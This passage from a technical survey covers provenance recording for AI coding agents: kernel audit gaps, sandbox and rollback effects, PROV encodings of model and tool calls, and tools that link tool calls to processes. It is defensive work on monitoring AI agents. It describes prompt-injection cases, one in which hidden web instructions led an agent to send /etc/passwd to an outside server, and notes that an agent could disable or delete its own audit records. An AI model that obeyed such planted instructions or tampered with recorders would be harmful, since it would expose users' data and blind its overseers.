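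Ordinary system calls can cause a similar problem because they take time and can overlap. The hook runs before the data moves, so the order in which a recorder observes two calls may differ from the order in which their data moved. In the model used by Georget and colleagues, each flow therefore has a start and an end. If one flow into an object lasts from s₁ to e₁, and another out of it lasts from s₂ to e₂, data could have passed from the first to the second whenever

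s₁ < e₂.

The usual rule, t₁ < t₂, uses one timestamp per event and can miss a dependency between overlapping calls. Georget and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their tracking method misses no flow in their model and that any smaller approximation would miss some. A provenance graph whose edges have start and end times could apply the same condition during a search, but the search would return more false dependencies.

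One process can affect another through the time an operation takes or the state of the processor's cache. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their system, Linux Provenance Modules, cannot observe either channel, so its graph misses these influences. The kernel also doesn't see which text a user copies to the clipboard, but Linux Provenance Modules approximates this flow by treating every file the program had opened for reading as a possible source. This adds false edges to the graph but doesn't leave out real ones.

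New kernel versions can also reopen gaps. Verification of hook placement applies only to the source code that was examined, and a later kernel may add another way to move data. Recorders that log a fixed list of system calls are more likely to have gaps, because they miss a new call until someone adds it to the list.

### Dropped events and a stopped recorder

Unlike Linux Provenance Modules, most recorders let the host continue when they cannot keep up, and so lose records. According to the pkg.go.dev page for *go-audit*, a collector for Linux Audit events, the program reports a buffer space error when it receives data more slowly than the system generates it. The page suggests enlarging the buffer or, preferably, reducing the data. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) studied recent audit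 systems designed to preserve evidence after an attacker takes over the operating system, and found that slow logging pipelines prevented these systems from generating entries for the vast majority of attack events.

One busy program can cause record losses for all the others. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) attributes this to collectors that do not limit how much of their capacity each program can use. An AI agent can cause such losses without any bad intent by running a large build or test suite, which generates events quickly, and the lost records might concern a different process.

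Small losses add up over long paths. In the worked example, one route from A to the outgoing email has six edges, through the crontab, cron, P2, report.csv and the mail program to connection S. If a recorder keeps each event with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it keeps the whole route with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The search may still find the email by another route, such as the one through fix.py. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows that capturing 90% of events is a low standard for forward tracking.

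The recorder also has to keep running. Many AI agents run under their operator's own account, and if that account can stop the recorder or delete its files, so can the agent, by mistake or deliberately. Netdata's *Linux Audit Subsystem* page notes that even querying the audit system requires root privileges or the CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL capability. That capability also lets a process change audit settings, so an agent's account should not have it. Running the agent without administrator rights and sending records to another machine as they arrive protect against most of these cases.

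Cryptography can expose later changes to a stored record. Pasquier and colleagues tested a scheme in which the hash of each node v covers its incoming edges e₁ to e_k and the hashes of the nodes u₁ to u_k at their other ends:

h(v) = H(v, e₁, h(u₁), …, e_k, h(u_k)).

Changing any node then changes the hash of everything that depends on it. Signing each hash increased PostMark's running time from 127 to 226 seconds, and Pasquier and colleagues judged the scheme impractical for whole-system capture. Mishra and Sekar's later design has far less overhead because it protects log records instead of graph nodes. Neither approach can recover events that the recorder missed.

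### What a missing edge means

Suppose the graph contains no edge from A to a file called notes.txt between 10:00 and 10:10. The operator may conclude that A did not write to notes.txt through any interface that the recorder covers, if these conditions hold:

- The recorder ran throughout the ten minutes, and neither the agent nor anyone else could alter it, the kernel or the stored records.
- The recorder lost no events in that period. This requires a count of lost records, such as the one Linux Audit keeps, or a recorder that blocks operations it cannot record.
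- The configuration did not filter out A, notes.txt or the relevant calls.
- Someone had checked the recorder's coverage on that kernel version, including how it handles mapped memory and overlapping calls.

A missing edge is only weak evidence if any condition fails. Even if all of them hold, it rules out only a direct connection between A and notes.txt. A could have changed the file through another process, so the operator also has to check that no path leads from A to the file. The conditions must then hold for every process and object along the possible routes, throughout the period the search covers. Even then, a missing path does not rule out influence through timing or other covert channels, a refused attempt to open the file, or anything a remote server did with data that A had sent it.

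## Capture inside containers and disposable sandboxes

Operators often run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do, and may delete the sandbox when the session ends. How much a recorder on the host can capture depends on which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of the system. The kernel creates this view with namespaces, each of which gives the group its own set of one kind of resource, such as process numbers, file paths or network ports. The host's recorder still receives every system call, but some of the names in its records are the ones used inside the container.

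gVisor puts another layer between the agent and the host. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents, gVisor's user-space kernel, the Sentry, intercepts every system call from the agent's container. The host's kernel receives only the calls that the Sentry makes itself.

A micro-virtual machine (micro-VM) runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on virtual hardware. The host typically has access only to a virtual disk and a virtual network device. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an early-stage sandbox that has no network device. The guest has three numbered channels to the host: one for commands and files, one for outgoing connections, and one for start-up settings.

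| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the agent's calls | What the host can record of the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Every event, with some process numbers and paths that are valid only inside the container |
| gVisor | The Sentry, outside the host's kernel | The Sentry's calls, which don't show whether A or P1 caused them |
| Micro-VM | The guest's | Disk and network activity; in Tracekit Box, also the commands the host started and a final list of file changes |

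The recorder has to run in the guest to capture P1 reading sales.csv inside a micro-VM. The operator supplies the guest kernel, so installing a modified one such as CamFlow's is easier than replacing the kernel of a shared host. However, an agent that gains control of the guest kernel can falsify the recorder's output. Ghosh treats everything in the guest as untrusted, including the sandbox's helper program. A host-side log of what crossed the boundary is therefore still useful alongside a guest recorder.

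### How namespaces break a graph

Suppose the AI agent runs in a container and starts P1. Linux Audit records the return value of the call that creates P1, which is P1's process ID inside the container, say 12. P1's later records contain its process ID on the host, say 5120. A recorder that treats both as host process IDs draws an edge from A to process 12 and attaches the write to report.csv to process 5120, so a forward search from A misses the report. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) calls this fragmentation.

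Namespaces can also cause ambiguity, which merges separate objects into one node. The crontab inside A's container may have the same path as the host's crontab. If A edits its own crontab, a recorder that identifies files by path would connect A to the host's cron, P2 and the email on day 2, even though the host's cron never reads the container's file.

CLARION extends SPADE to correct both kinds of error.

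| Namespace | Error in the graph | CLARION's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | A child process loses its link to its parent | A kernel module looks up the child's number on the host |
| File paths (mount) | Files with the same path merge | Add the container's root directory on the host to the start of each path |
| Network | Sockets merge, or a connection loses its link to the right socket | Record how the host translates the container's addresses and ports |
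| Inter-process communication | Message queues or shared memory with the same identifier merge | Add the namespace's identifier to each object |

To find the container's root directory, CLARION relies on the system calls that container engines, the programs that create containers, usually make. The engine moves the container's first process into its new root directory with *chdir*, then calls *pivot_root* or *chroot* to make that directory the root. CLARION records the directory from the *chdir* call, and each child process inherits it from its parent.

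Chen and colleagues ran four nginx web-server containers at once on Docker. Without the corrections, SPADE's graph had 376 extra or missing nodes and 7,492 wrong edges out of about 119,000. On Mesos, another container platform, the same test produced 30,304 wrong edges out of about 67,000. These counts cover only errors in process creation and file access, so they are lower bounds on the total number of errors.

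Across ten services, CLARION increased container start time by 0.4% to 4.2% over SPADE, and it increased the size of a day's logs by 4.05%. Linux Audit, SPADE and CLARION together slowed container starts by 3.0% to 15.0%. The test timed repeated container starts, so it may not predict the overhead of a long agent session.

In a test with a known Docker vulnerability, the uncorrected graph wrongly implied that an attacker had compromised a library on the host, when the attacker had changed the container's copy. An operator using such a graph to check an AI agent's work could repair the wrong file. CamFlow avoids these errors because it uses the kernel's own objects, but Chen and colleagues point out that its graphs don't mark which nodes belong to which container.

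### An audit policy for each container

Most recorders apply one policy to the whole host, so recording one agent in detail can slow every other program. saBPF attaches eBPF programs to a control group (cgroup), a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Container engines normally give each container its own cgroup, and cgroups can be nested.

When a process reaches an LSM hook, saBPF finds the process's cgroup and walks up the hierarchy to the root, running every program attached to that hook at each level. A recorder attached to the agent's cgroup therefore runs only for the agent's events, while one attached to the root runs for every process on the host.

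*Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* tests this design with ProvBPF, a provenance recorder that can write its output in PROV. In 2021 benchmarks, ProvBPF slowed a Linux kernel build by 5% and PostMark by 16%, compared with 19% and 42% for CamFlow. The slowdown on server programs was 0% to 11%. ProvBPF is faster largely because it fixes its recording policy at compile time, whereas CamFlow checks each event against a policy at runtime. CamFlow's 19% is much higher than the figure its developers reported for a kernel build in 2017.

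saBPF itself requires changes to the host's kernel. Its record of a container also ends at the container's edge. If A writes report.csv to a directory shared with the host, and the host's mail program sends the file, ProvBPF attached only to A's container records the write but not the email. Finding the full blast radius also requires a recorder on the host.

### When the sandbox is deleted

Deleting a sandbox also deletes any log stored inside it. A recorder that streams its records out of the sandbox can still lose the last few if they are waiting in its buffers. The safe order is to stop the agent's processes, empty the recorder's buffers, confirm that the host has the final record, and only then delete the sandbox. Serverless platforms, which run customers' code in short-lived environments, have similar needs. Datta, Polinsky and colleagues (2022) presented *ALASTOR*, which they believe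 was the first auditing framework designed for such platforms.

The identifiers in the record also have to remain meaningful after the sandbox is gone. Once a Docker container is removed, the host paths recorded for its files no longer exist. A new container may reuse its process numbers and internal paths, and a new disk may reuse the old disk's inode numbers. Every record therefore needs a sandbox identifier that is never reused, and a file that leaves the sandbox needs a link to its copy on the host, such as a hash of its contents.

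After a sandbox is deleted, its files can affect the host only if the sandbox wrote them to a mounted volume (a host directory it can access) or something copied them out first. Tracekit Box copies them out. It puts a copy of the project on a read-only base disk and writes the agent's changes to a separate disk. Changes outside the project stay in memory and disappear with the sandbox. At the end, a helper program inside the sandbox reads the writable disk and produces a patch, which the host checks and applies to the original project file by file.

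In the worked example, fix.py and report.csv would reach the host in the patch and the crontab entry would disappear, so events 10 to 12 would not happen. But the host's graph would show the patching program as the writer of both files. To trace report.csv to P1 and sales.csv, an operator would need records from inside the guest and a link between the guest's version of the file and the host's.

### Rollback and cloned sandboxes

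Many agent tools can save a checkpoint and return to it later. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) examined 12 such systems and grouped them by what a checkpoint restores. Some restore only the agent framework's state, such as the conversation and task progress. Coding tools such as Cline restore project files and let the user choose whether to restore the conversation too. E2B, a cloud sandbox service, saves the whole filesystem and memory, including running processes. None of these checkpoints restores the state of external systems.

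If a tool saves a checkpoint just after the AI agent writes fix.py (event 4) and the operator restores the checkpoint at 10:12, the outcome depends on what the checkpoint covers.

| Change | Restore the whole virtual machine | Restore project files only |
|---|---|---|
| fix.py (event 4) | Live | Live |
| New report.csv (event 7) | Rolled back | Rolled back |
| Crontab entry (event 8) | Rolled back | Live |
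| Commit on the Git server (event 9) | Live | Live |
| Script output in the context window | Rolled back, if the agent ran inside the machine | Kept, unless the tool also restores the conversation |

If the rollback restores only project files, last week's report is back by 10:12, but cron still runs fix.py at 02:00 and overwrites it. A record that marked the session only as rolled back would not warn the operator of this.

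The provenance graph can misrepresent a rollback in two ways. If the tool copies old files back, the recorder captures an ordinary write to report.csv. In a versioned graph, the new version has an edge from the previous one, so a forward search from A still returns report.csv, although its contents predate the session. Other sandboxes restore files without writing to them. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes one that keeps existing files read-only and stores only the changes made since each checkpoint, so it can roll back by switching filesystem layers. Event 7 is then still the latest recorded write, and the graph shows the discarded version of report.csv as current.

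To avoid both errors, the recorder has to log the restore as its own event, with the checkpoint it used and the file versions it brought back. In PROV, the restore is an activity that used the checkpoint and generated a new version of report.csv. That version derives from last week's file and has no edge from event 7. PROV's wasInvalidatedBy relation can mark the version from event 7 as gone.

The graph should still keep the abandoned events. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a rewind adds a boundary to an append-only log and restores files from an undo journal. Abandoned work can still matter because information from it may survive. *Planarian* (2026), a tool that rolls back local and remote state together, leaves the agent's context unchanged, so its failed attempts remain there. If A had already read P1's output, the path from sales.csv through P1 to A remains valid after the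 rollback, and anything A writes later may depend on the sales figures.

Cloning is harder to represent, because the original can keep running. E2B can start several sandboxes from one snapshot, and report.csv might then have different contents in each. Marking one version as invalid for the whole graph would be wrong. The graph instead needs a separate history for each branch. If branch b starts from checkpoint c of branch p, its history is

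H(b) = (H(p) up to c) + (events recorded in b).

A write is live in b if it belongs to H(b) and nothing later in H(b) replaced or deleted what it wrote. Event 7 is therefore live in the original sandbox but absent from a clone started before it. This rule covers only state that the checkpoint saves. A shared volume or the Git server has a single history that every branch can change, so a search must also include what abandoned branches sent there.

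Cloning can also produce duplicate identifiers in the record. CamFlow stores its identifiers for the machine, the boot and each object in the guest's memory, so a memory snapshot copies them. Two clones could then give the same identifier to different processes, and a combined graph would merge those processes. The host should therefore assign each restored copy a new branch identifier before its recorder resumes. Logs kept by agent software also need to distinguish branches. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes forks that copy the parent's events up to the cutoff and then number their own events separately. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) requires branch identifiers that are unique across the whole record, and checkpoints that refer to nodes that never change.

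Wu and colleagues showed that restoring only part of an agent's state can create a security risk. In their test, a malicious add-on instructed Hermes, a general-purpose AI agent, to remove malware from a project and scan the result. Hermes saved a checkpoint of the infected files just before removing the malware, and the cleaned project passed the scan. The add-on then caused an error, and the user rolled the files back to the checkpoint. Hermes released the infected project because its memory still included the successful scan. A graph with file versions would show that the scan had read the cleaned files and that the current files came from the infected checkpoint.

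*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check for workflows in which the user changes an instruction or some data midway. Each item has a version number, and each step records which parts it read. The software keeps a completed step only if nothing it depends on has changed since it ran. On two agent frameworks, this required 40.6% to 56.0% fewer model calls than starting again. In all 48 test cases without detailed records of what each step had read, the software had to redo as much work as a full restart.

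## Writing model calls, prompts and tool calls in PROV

A kernel recorder can show that the AI agent's process read issue.md at 10:00, but not that the model requested the file or what the operator had typed. The agent's own software has that information. To search both records together, an operator needs them in the same vocabulary. PROV can represent both, although it represents some parts of an agent session poorly.

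### The first turn in PROV-N

W3C's *PROV-N* (2013) defines a text notation for PROV. In the worked example, the first turn starts with the operator's request to repair the sales report. The model responds with a tool call to read issue.md. The agent's software then reads the file (event 2) and keeps its contents as the tool result. The turn involves seven entities. The prefix *ex:* marks names invented for this example.

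```
entity(ex:request, [prov:label="Repair the sales report"])
entity(ex:prompt1, [prov:type='prov:Collection'])
hadMember(ex:prompt1, ex:request)
entity(ex:model, [prov:type='ex:AIModel', ex:version="2026-09-01"])
entity(ex:response1, [prov:type='ex:Response'])
entity(ex:issue_v1, [prov:type='ex:FileVersion'])
entity(ex:result1, [prov:type='ex:ToolResult'])
entity(ex:instructions, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
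```

The first line is the operator's request. The second is the full text the software sends to the model. Its type, collection, lets the record list the pieces of that text, and the third line lists the request as one of them. The next four lines are the model version, the model's response, the version of issue.md the agent read, and the tool result. The last line is the agent's standing instructions. PROV calls an entity a plan if it sets out steps that an agent intends to follow.

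The prompt for the second turn would be another collection, containing the request, the first response and the first tool result, so the record does not have to store the earlier text again. The text of each piece can go in PROV's *prov:value* attribute, or the record can hold a hash of the text, with the text itself stored elsewhere.

```
activity(ex:call1, 2026-10-01T10:00:00, 2026-10-01T10:00:05)
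activity(ex:tool1, 2026-10-01T10:00:05, 2026-10-01T10:00:06)
agent(ex:operator, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
```

The two activities are the model call and the tool run, each with a start and end time. The two PROV agents are the operator and the AI agent's software.

```
used(ex:call1, ex:prompt1, -)
used(ex:call1, ex:model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:response1, ex:call1, -)
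wasStartedBy(ex:tool1, ex:response1, ex:call1, -)
used(ex:tool1, ex:response1, -)
used(ex:u1; ex:tool1, ex:issue_v1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:g1; ex:result1, ex:tool1, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:result1, ex:issue_v1, ex:tool1, ex:g1, ex:u1)
```

A dash marks an omitted value, here the time. The first three lines record that the model call used the prompt and the model and generated the response. The fourth records that the response triggered the tool run and that the model call generated this trigger. W3C treats starting an activity and supplying its input as separate facts, so the fifth line records that the tool run also used the response, which contains the file name.

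The last three lines describe the file read. *ex:u1* identifies this use of issue.md, and *ex:g1* identifies the generation of the tool result. The derivation refers to both, so a program can trace exactly how the file led to the result. Derivations in PROV must be asserted, and the agent's software can assert this one because its file-reading tool returns the file's contents. It would have no such basis for a tool that runs an arbitrary script.

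```
wasAttributedTo(ex:request, ex:operator)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:call1, ex:assistant, ex:instructions)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:tool1, ex:assistant, ex:instructions)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:operator, ex:call1)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:operator, ex:tool1)
```

These lines assign responsibility. The operator wrote the request, and the assistant carried out the model call and the tool run under its standing instructions, acting for the operator in both. Naming the activity in each delegation matters because, under the rules for valid PROV records in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013), a delegation without a named activity holds for some unspecified activity, not for everything the assistant did.

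### Choices about models and sub-agents

The example treats the model as an entity, since each call uses a fixed version of it. PROV also allows the model to be a PROV agent, or both. Making it only an entity leaves responsibility with the assistant and the operator. The record can also add the model's provider as an organisation associated with the call. If the provider offers a model under a general name and updates it, each version needs its own entity. PROV's specializationOf relation can link each version to the general name.

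Some AI agents start sub-agents, which are further model loops with their own context windows. A sub-agent can be a PROV agent that acts for the assistant, which in turn acts for the operator:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:subagent, ex:assistant, ex:call7)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:operator, ex:call7)
```

Both lines are necessary because PROV has no rule that extends delegation along a chain. If the sub-agent runs inside the assistant's process, the kernel has one process and one account for both, so the distinction between them exists only in the agent-level record.

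### PROV-AGENT and Flowcept

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV for scientific workflows in which AI agents work alongside ordinary computing tasks. It adds classes to each of PROV's three types.

| PROV type | PROV-AGENT classes |
|---|---|
| Activity | Campaign, Workflow and Task; AgentTool for a tool execution; AIModelInvocation for a model call |
| Entity | Prompt, ResponseData and AIModel; DomainData for the workflow's own data; SchedulingData for where a task ran; TelemetryData for measurements such as processor use |
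| PROV agent | AIAgent |

Souza and colleagues record settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's responses vary, as attributes of the AIModel entity. An entity's attributes are supposed to stay fixed, so a session that changed the temperature between calls would need two AIModel entities. Recording temperature on the model call instead would avoid this.

The terms for tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools and data, in which programs called MCP servers offer the tools. Souza and colleagues built their recorder into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. When an MCP server starts, Flowcept creates an AIAgent with an identifier and a name. Developers add a decorator, a single line above each tool's code, and Flowcept records an AgentTool activity with the tool's inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A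 wrapper around the model's programming interface records each prompt and response, along with details of the model. If the tool depends on a model's response, Flowcept links the two activities with wasInformedBy.

In their example, the tool calls the model to assess the output of a physics simulation. In a coding agent, the model's response usually requests the tool. The same relation fits both cases, because the tool uses something the model call generated. The decorator is a bigger limitation for a coding agent, because it captures only a function's arguments and return value. If a tool runs a shell command that edits ten files and returns only "done", the edits will be missing from Flowcept's record unless something else reports them.

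Flowcept uses two record types instead of storing a node for each class, according to its *Data Schemas*. A Workflow record holds the context of a run, and a Task record holds one unit of work with its inputs, outputs and timing. Agents appear as fields in these records, prompts and responses mostly as values in the *used* and *generated* fields, and relations as identifiers that point to other records. This keeps capture simple, but a program has to build the graph from those fields before combining it with a kernel graph.

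Souza and colleagues tested the design on an imitation of a metal 3D-printing workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was developing. Sensors at the printer collect data on each printed layer. A supercomputer runs a physics model that predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer and scores them. An AI agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, a language model in the cloud, and chooses a setting. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one error can affect every later layer. The direct link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

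They demonstrated five queries on the combined graph:

- Trace a decision back to the first sensor data.
- Find the decision for layer 2, the scores available for it and the model's stated reasoning.
- Retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.
- Follow a decision forward to everything it influenced.
- Find where an error began and how it spread.

The forward query follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links to the last layer. Because every decision is an input to the next, the query returns all later decisions, including any that would have been the same without the error. The demonstration shows that one graph can connect a prompt to its effects across three sites. Souza and colleagues did not measure the recorder's overhead or how the graph grows, although they note that a print can run to thousands of layers.

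### Blocked actions in SPEAR

PROV's relations describe things that happened, so they cannot record an action that a security policy blocked. *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) adds blocked actions to the record of a small coding agent. The agent runs on SPEAR, an engine that executes a flowchart of steps such as running tests, analysing errors and applying a fix. SPEAR stores the workflow and its history as RDF, a W3C format that represents data as three-part statements called triples.

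Each action has a status such as completed, failed or blocked. The record of a blocked action can also include the reason, the policy's identifier and the decision. In the paper's example, the agent attempts a shell command, and the recorded reason for blocking it is "policy: no network commands". An operator can query for actions that SPEAR blocked, for the order of actions in a run, and for actions that share a file with a given one. The agent also marks actions that a developer might replay to test a different choice, but it can't yet run such tests.

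In 15 runs on a small Python project with failing tests, the agent fixed the tests every time. The three kinds of query had median times between 12.7 and 30.6 milliseconds. The graphs were small, with at most 2,058 triples, and all came from one repeatable task. Aryan and Ekaputra had not yet tested whether the query answers were accurate or helped developers.

SPEAR links each action to the previous one with wasInformedBy to record their order. In PROV, however, wasInformedBy implies that data passed between the two actions, so software that applies W3C's rules would infer that the blocked command had received data from the test run before it. A separate relation for order would avoid this unintended inference.

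SPEAR also links an action to a file with `used` whether the action edited the file or only read it. The query for affected actions finds any two actions that used the same file, and the published pattern doesn't check which came first. In the worked example, the query would connect the edit of `fix.py` to the run of `fix.py`, but not to the email, which is several files further on. Recording edits with `wasGeneratedBy`, with a new entity for each version, would let a search follow the whole path.

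### Putting kernel records in the same terms

A kernel graph can use the mapping in CamFlow's export, where file versions are entities, processes are activities and accounts are PROV agents. In the table, report_v1 is last week's report and report_v2 is the one P1 wrote.

| Kernel record | PROV-N |
|---|---|
| P1 runs under an account | `wasAssociatedWith(ex:P1, ex:account, -)` |
| A starts P1 | `wasStartedBy(ex:P1, -, ex:A, -)` |
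| P1 loads fix.py | `used(ex:P1, ex:fix_v1, -)` |
| P1 reads sales.csv | `used(ex:P1, ex:sales_v1, -)` |
| P1 writes report.csv | `wasGeneratedBy(ex:report_v2, ex:P1, -)` |
| The old contents disappear | `wasInvalidatedBy(ex:report_v1, ex:P1, -)` |

If the AI agent has its own account, the first line separates its work from the operator's even without an agent-level record.

The second line has a dash in place of the trigger to avoid a false inference. De Nies's rules infer that the activity that starts a process also generated its trigger. On day 2, cron starts P2 to run fix.py, so naming fix.py as the trigger would imply that cron wrote it. An operator searching for the script's author would then find both cron and the AI agent.

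W3C expects a revision to contain substantial content from the original. P1 replaced last week's report completely, so the two versions may have nothing in common except their name, and recording the new one as a revision of the old one may be wrong. The record can instead link both versions to the file in general, with specializationOf(ex:report_v2, ex:report) and the same for report_v1. This relation does not imply influence, so a search for causes need not follow it.

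PROV represents both deletion and replacement with wasInvalidatedBy, so a query for deleted files has to check that no later version exists. It also has to require a named activity, because De Nies's rules infer an unnamed invalidation for every declared entity, including files still on disk. On Linux, a process that already has a file open can keep reading it after its name is deleted, but PROV doesn't allow an entity to be used after its invalidation. A recorder should therefore represent the file's name separately from its contents, and invalidate the entity for the contents only when the contents are gone.

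Uncertain links are harder to represent because PROV's core has no construct for probability. Suppose an analyst's software estimates a 60% chance that report.csv contains figures from sales.csv. The software can attach its own attribute, such as `ex:confidence="0.6"`, to a wasDerivedFrom statement, but PROV gives no meaning to attributes from other vocabularies. A program that doesn't recognise this one will treat the derivation as certain. The more general relation wasInfluencedBy has the same problem because it also asserts that influence occurred. It is safer to record only that an activity used sales.csv (used) and generated report.csv (wasGeneratedBy), and to keep the estimate in a separate set of statements.

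PROV also has no relation for one activity being part of another. Recording that the first turn's model call and tool run both happened inside process A therefore requires adding a new relation or attribute.

### Checking a record, and keeping its sources apart

De Nies's rules define when a set of PROV statements is valid, meaning that it describes a consistent history. A program can check this in three steps:

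1. Add everything that the rules allow it to infer, and merge statements about the same identifier. If they conflict, the record is invalid.
2. Build a graph of events in which each edge means "no later than" or "strictly before". For instance, a file's generation can be no later than any use of it. If a cycle contains a "strictly before" edge, the record is invalid.
3. Check types and forbidden patterns. For example, no identifier can belong to both an entity and an activity.

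Suppose a recorder keeps only one entity for the crontab in event 8, and A both uses and generates it. The record passes validation even if it puts the use at 10:08:00 and the generation at 10:08:01, because the ordering check ignores clock times. If the recorder also asserts that the new crontab derives from the old one, the entity derives from itself, and the record fails because a derived entity must be strictly newer than its source. With separate entities for the old and new versions, the record passes.

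Ignoring clock times is useful when records come from machines whose clocks disagree, such as a host and a model provider's server. But records of the same activity must agree on its start time. If the agent's log and the kernel's record use the same identifier for a command but give start times a second apart, the merged record fails the first step of the check. Recording the tool call and the process as two linked activities avoids the conflict.

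A record can pass the check and still be false or incomplete. It might omit the write to the crontab, or contain a false account from the agent's software.

PROV's bundles help with the question of whom to believe. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so the record can include who produced it and when. An operator could keep the agent's log in one bundle and the kernel's record in another:

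```
entity(ex:agent_log, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:agent_log, ex:assistant)
entity(ex:kernel_log, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:kernel_log, ex:recorder)
```

A third bundle could hold the uncertain links, attributed to the software that estimated them. A search could then leave out that bundle or report which results depend on it.

The validity check treats each bundle separately, so it won't detect contradictions between the agent's log and the kernel's record. To compare them, software has to combine their statements in a new bundle, which can be recorded as derived from both originals. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) also lists PROV-LINKS, a Note that introduces a way to link across bundles. Either way, the software must first work out which identifiers in the two records refer to the same thing. For files, it can compare paths and content hashes. For a command,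 it has to match the tool call in the agent's log to a process in the kernel's record.

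## Linking an agent's tool calls to kernel events

When the AI agent in the worked example runs its repair script, the agent's log and the kernel both record the action. The log contains a tool call with an identifier such as *call_7*, the command `python fix.py` and the output. The kernel's record contains a process with a number such as 5120, its parent, and the files it read and wrote. Neither record includes the other's identifier, so a cross-layer link connects the tool call to the process.

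Without such a link, an operator can trace a wrong figure in report.csv back to A, but A is one process for the whole session, and any of perhaps hundreds of turns could have led to the script.

Agent logs can record the agent's own activity well. Anthropic's *monitoring usage* describes a beta feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, that links each prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggers. But Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that a declared command doesn't prove that the process ran, and that a process's connection to a server doesn't show which agent action caused it. They also argue that a wrong link can do more damage than a missing one because it can attribute one agent's action to another.

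### Reading model traffic at the encryption library

AgentSight, an open-source tool, records the prompts and responses without modifying the agent or using its log, so errors in the log don't affect the recorded text. This traffic is normally encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, so a recorder on the network captures only encrypted bytes. But the agent's program first passes the readable text to a function called *SSL_write* in its encryption library, and it receives decrypted text from *SSL_read*. eBPF programs can also attach to functions outside the kernel, using probes called uprobes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts uprobes on these two functions and reassembles the streamed responses outside the kernel.

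The encryption functions are hard to find in Claude Code. Many programs share one copy of the encryption library, where a tool can look up the functions by name, but Claude Code has its own copy built in, with the names removed. According to eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), AgentSight's developers located the functions by comparing byte patterns with open-source builds of Bun, the JavaScript runtime inside Claude Code. A later build that compiles differently might need new patterns. AgentSight's documentation also lists Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and OpenClaw as agents it can observe.

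This method requires administrator-level privileges on the host. It also creates a new store of sensitive data, since the captured text can include prompts, file paths and request headers, according to the documentation for an AgentSight release. An agent that used a model on the same machine over an unencrypted connection would not call these functions, so a recorder would need another probe.

### AgentSight: process tree, time and arguments

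AgentSight's second source is the kernel. Its eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections, and an in-kernel filter passes on only events from the agent and its descendants. A program outside the kernel then matches these events to the model's responses. For event 5, in which A runs fix.py, the match could go as follows:

1. At 10:05:00.0, *SSL_read* returns a response that requests `python fix.py`.
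2. At 10:05:00.2, the kernel reports a new process, P1. The process tree shows that A is its parent.
3. P1 started 200 milliseconds after the response, inside the time window, which is 100 to 500 milliseconds long.
4. The text "fix.py" appears in both the response and P1's arguments.

All the signals agree here, but small changes can remove some of them. If A first asks the operator to approve the command and the operator takes 20 seconds, P1 starts outside the window. If a response requests two commands at once, both new processes fit the tree and the window, so only the arguments can distinguish them, and if the commands are identical, nothing distinguishes them. Zheng and colleagues give no rule for weighing signals that disagree, and they did not measure how often the links are wrong.

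AgentSight then gives the linked trace to another language model, which writes an analysis and a confidence score. In one test, an agent was asked to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent read /etc/passwd, the list of the machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, and its correlation engine merged them into 37. The analysing model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's task. The roughly 14-fold reduction doesn't measure whether the engine linked each event to the right response, and the testers had planted the attack themselves.

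Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with and without AgentSight.

| Task (AgentSight, 2025) | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. Differences of about a second on tasks that involve a language model are hard to interpret from three runs, because the model's response time also varies.

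### ExecWeave: a link only when one process fits

ExecWeave gets tool calls from the agent's own log or a hook in its framework. An optional component then tries to match each declared command to a process. It searches from the command's recorded time until 3 seconds have passed, the log records the result, or the agent declares its next command, whichever comes first. A process that started in this period is a candidate if its program name fits the command or if its arguments after the program name are the same as the command's.

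Let s be the declared command and K(s) the set of candidates. The rule is

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise,

where r is a process and ⊥ means that ExecWeave makes no link. With two candidates it makes none, even if one started much closer to the declaration. It attaches a score between 0.80 and 0.95 to each link, but the score isn't a probability and plays no part in the choice. ExecWeave also marks the link as inferred and not causal, and keeps the identifiers of the supporting events so that an operator can check them.

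Every edge in the resulting graph has a grade for the kind of evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence |
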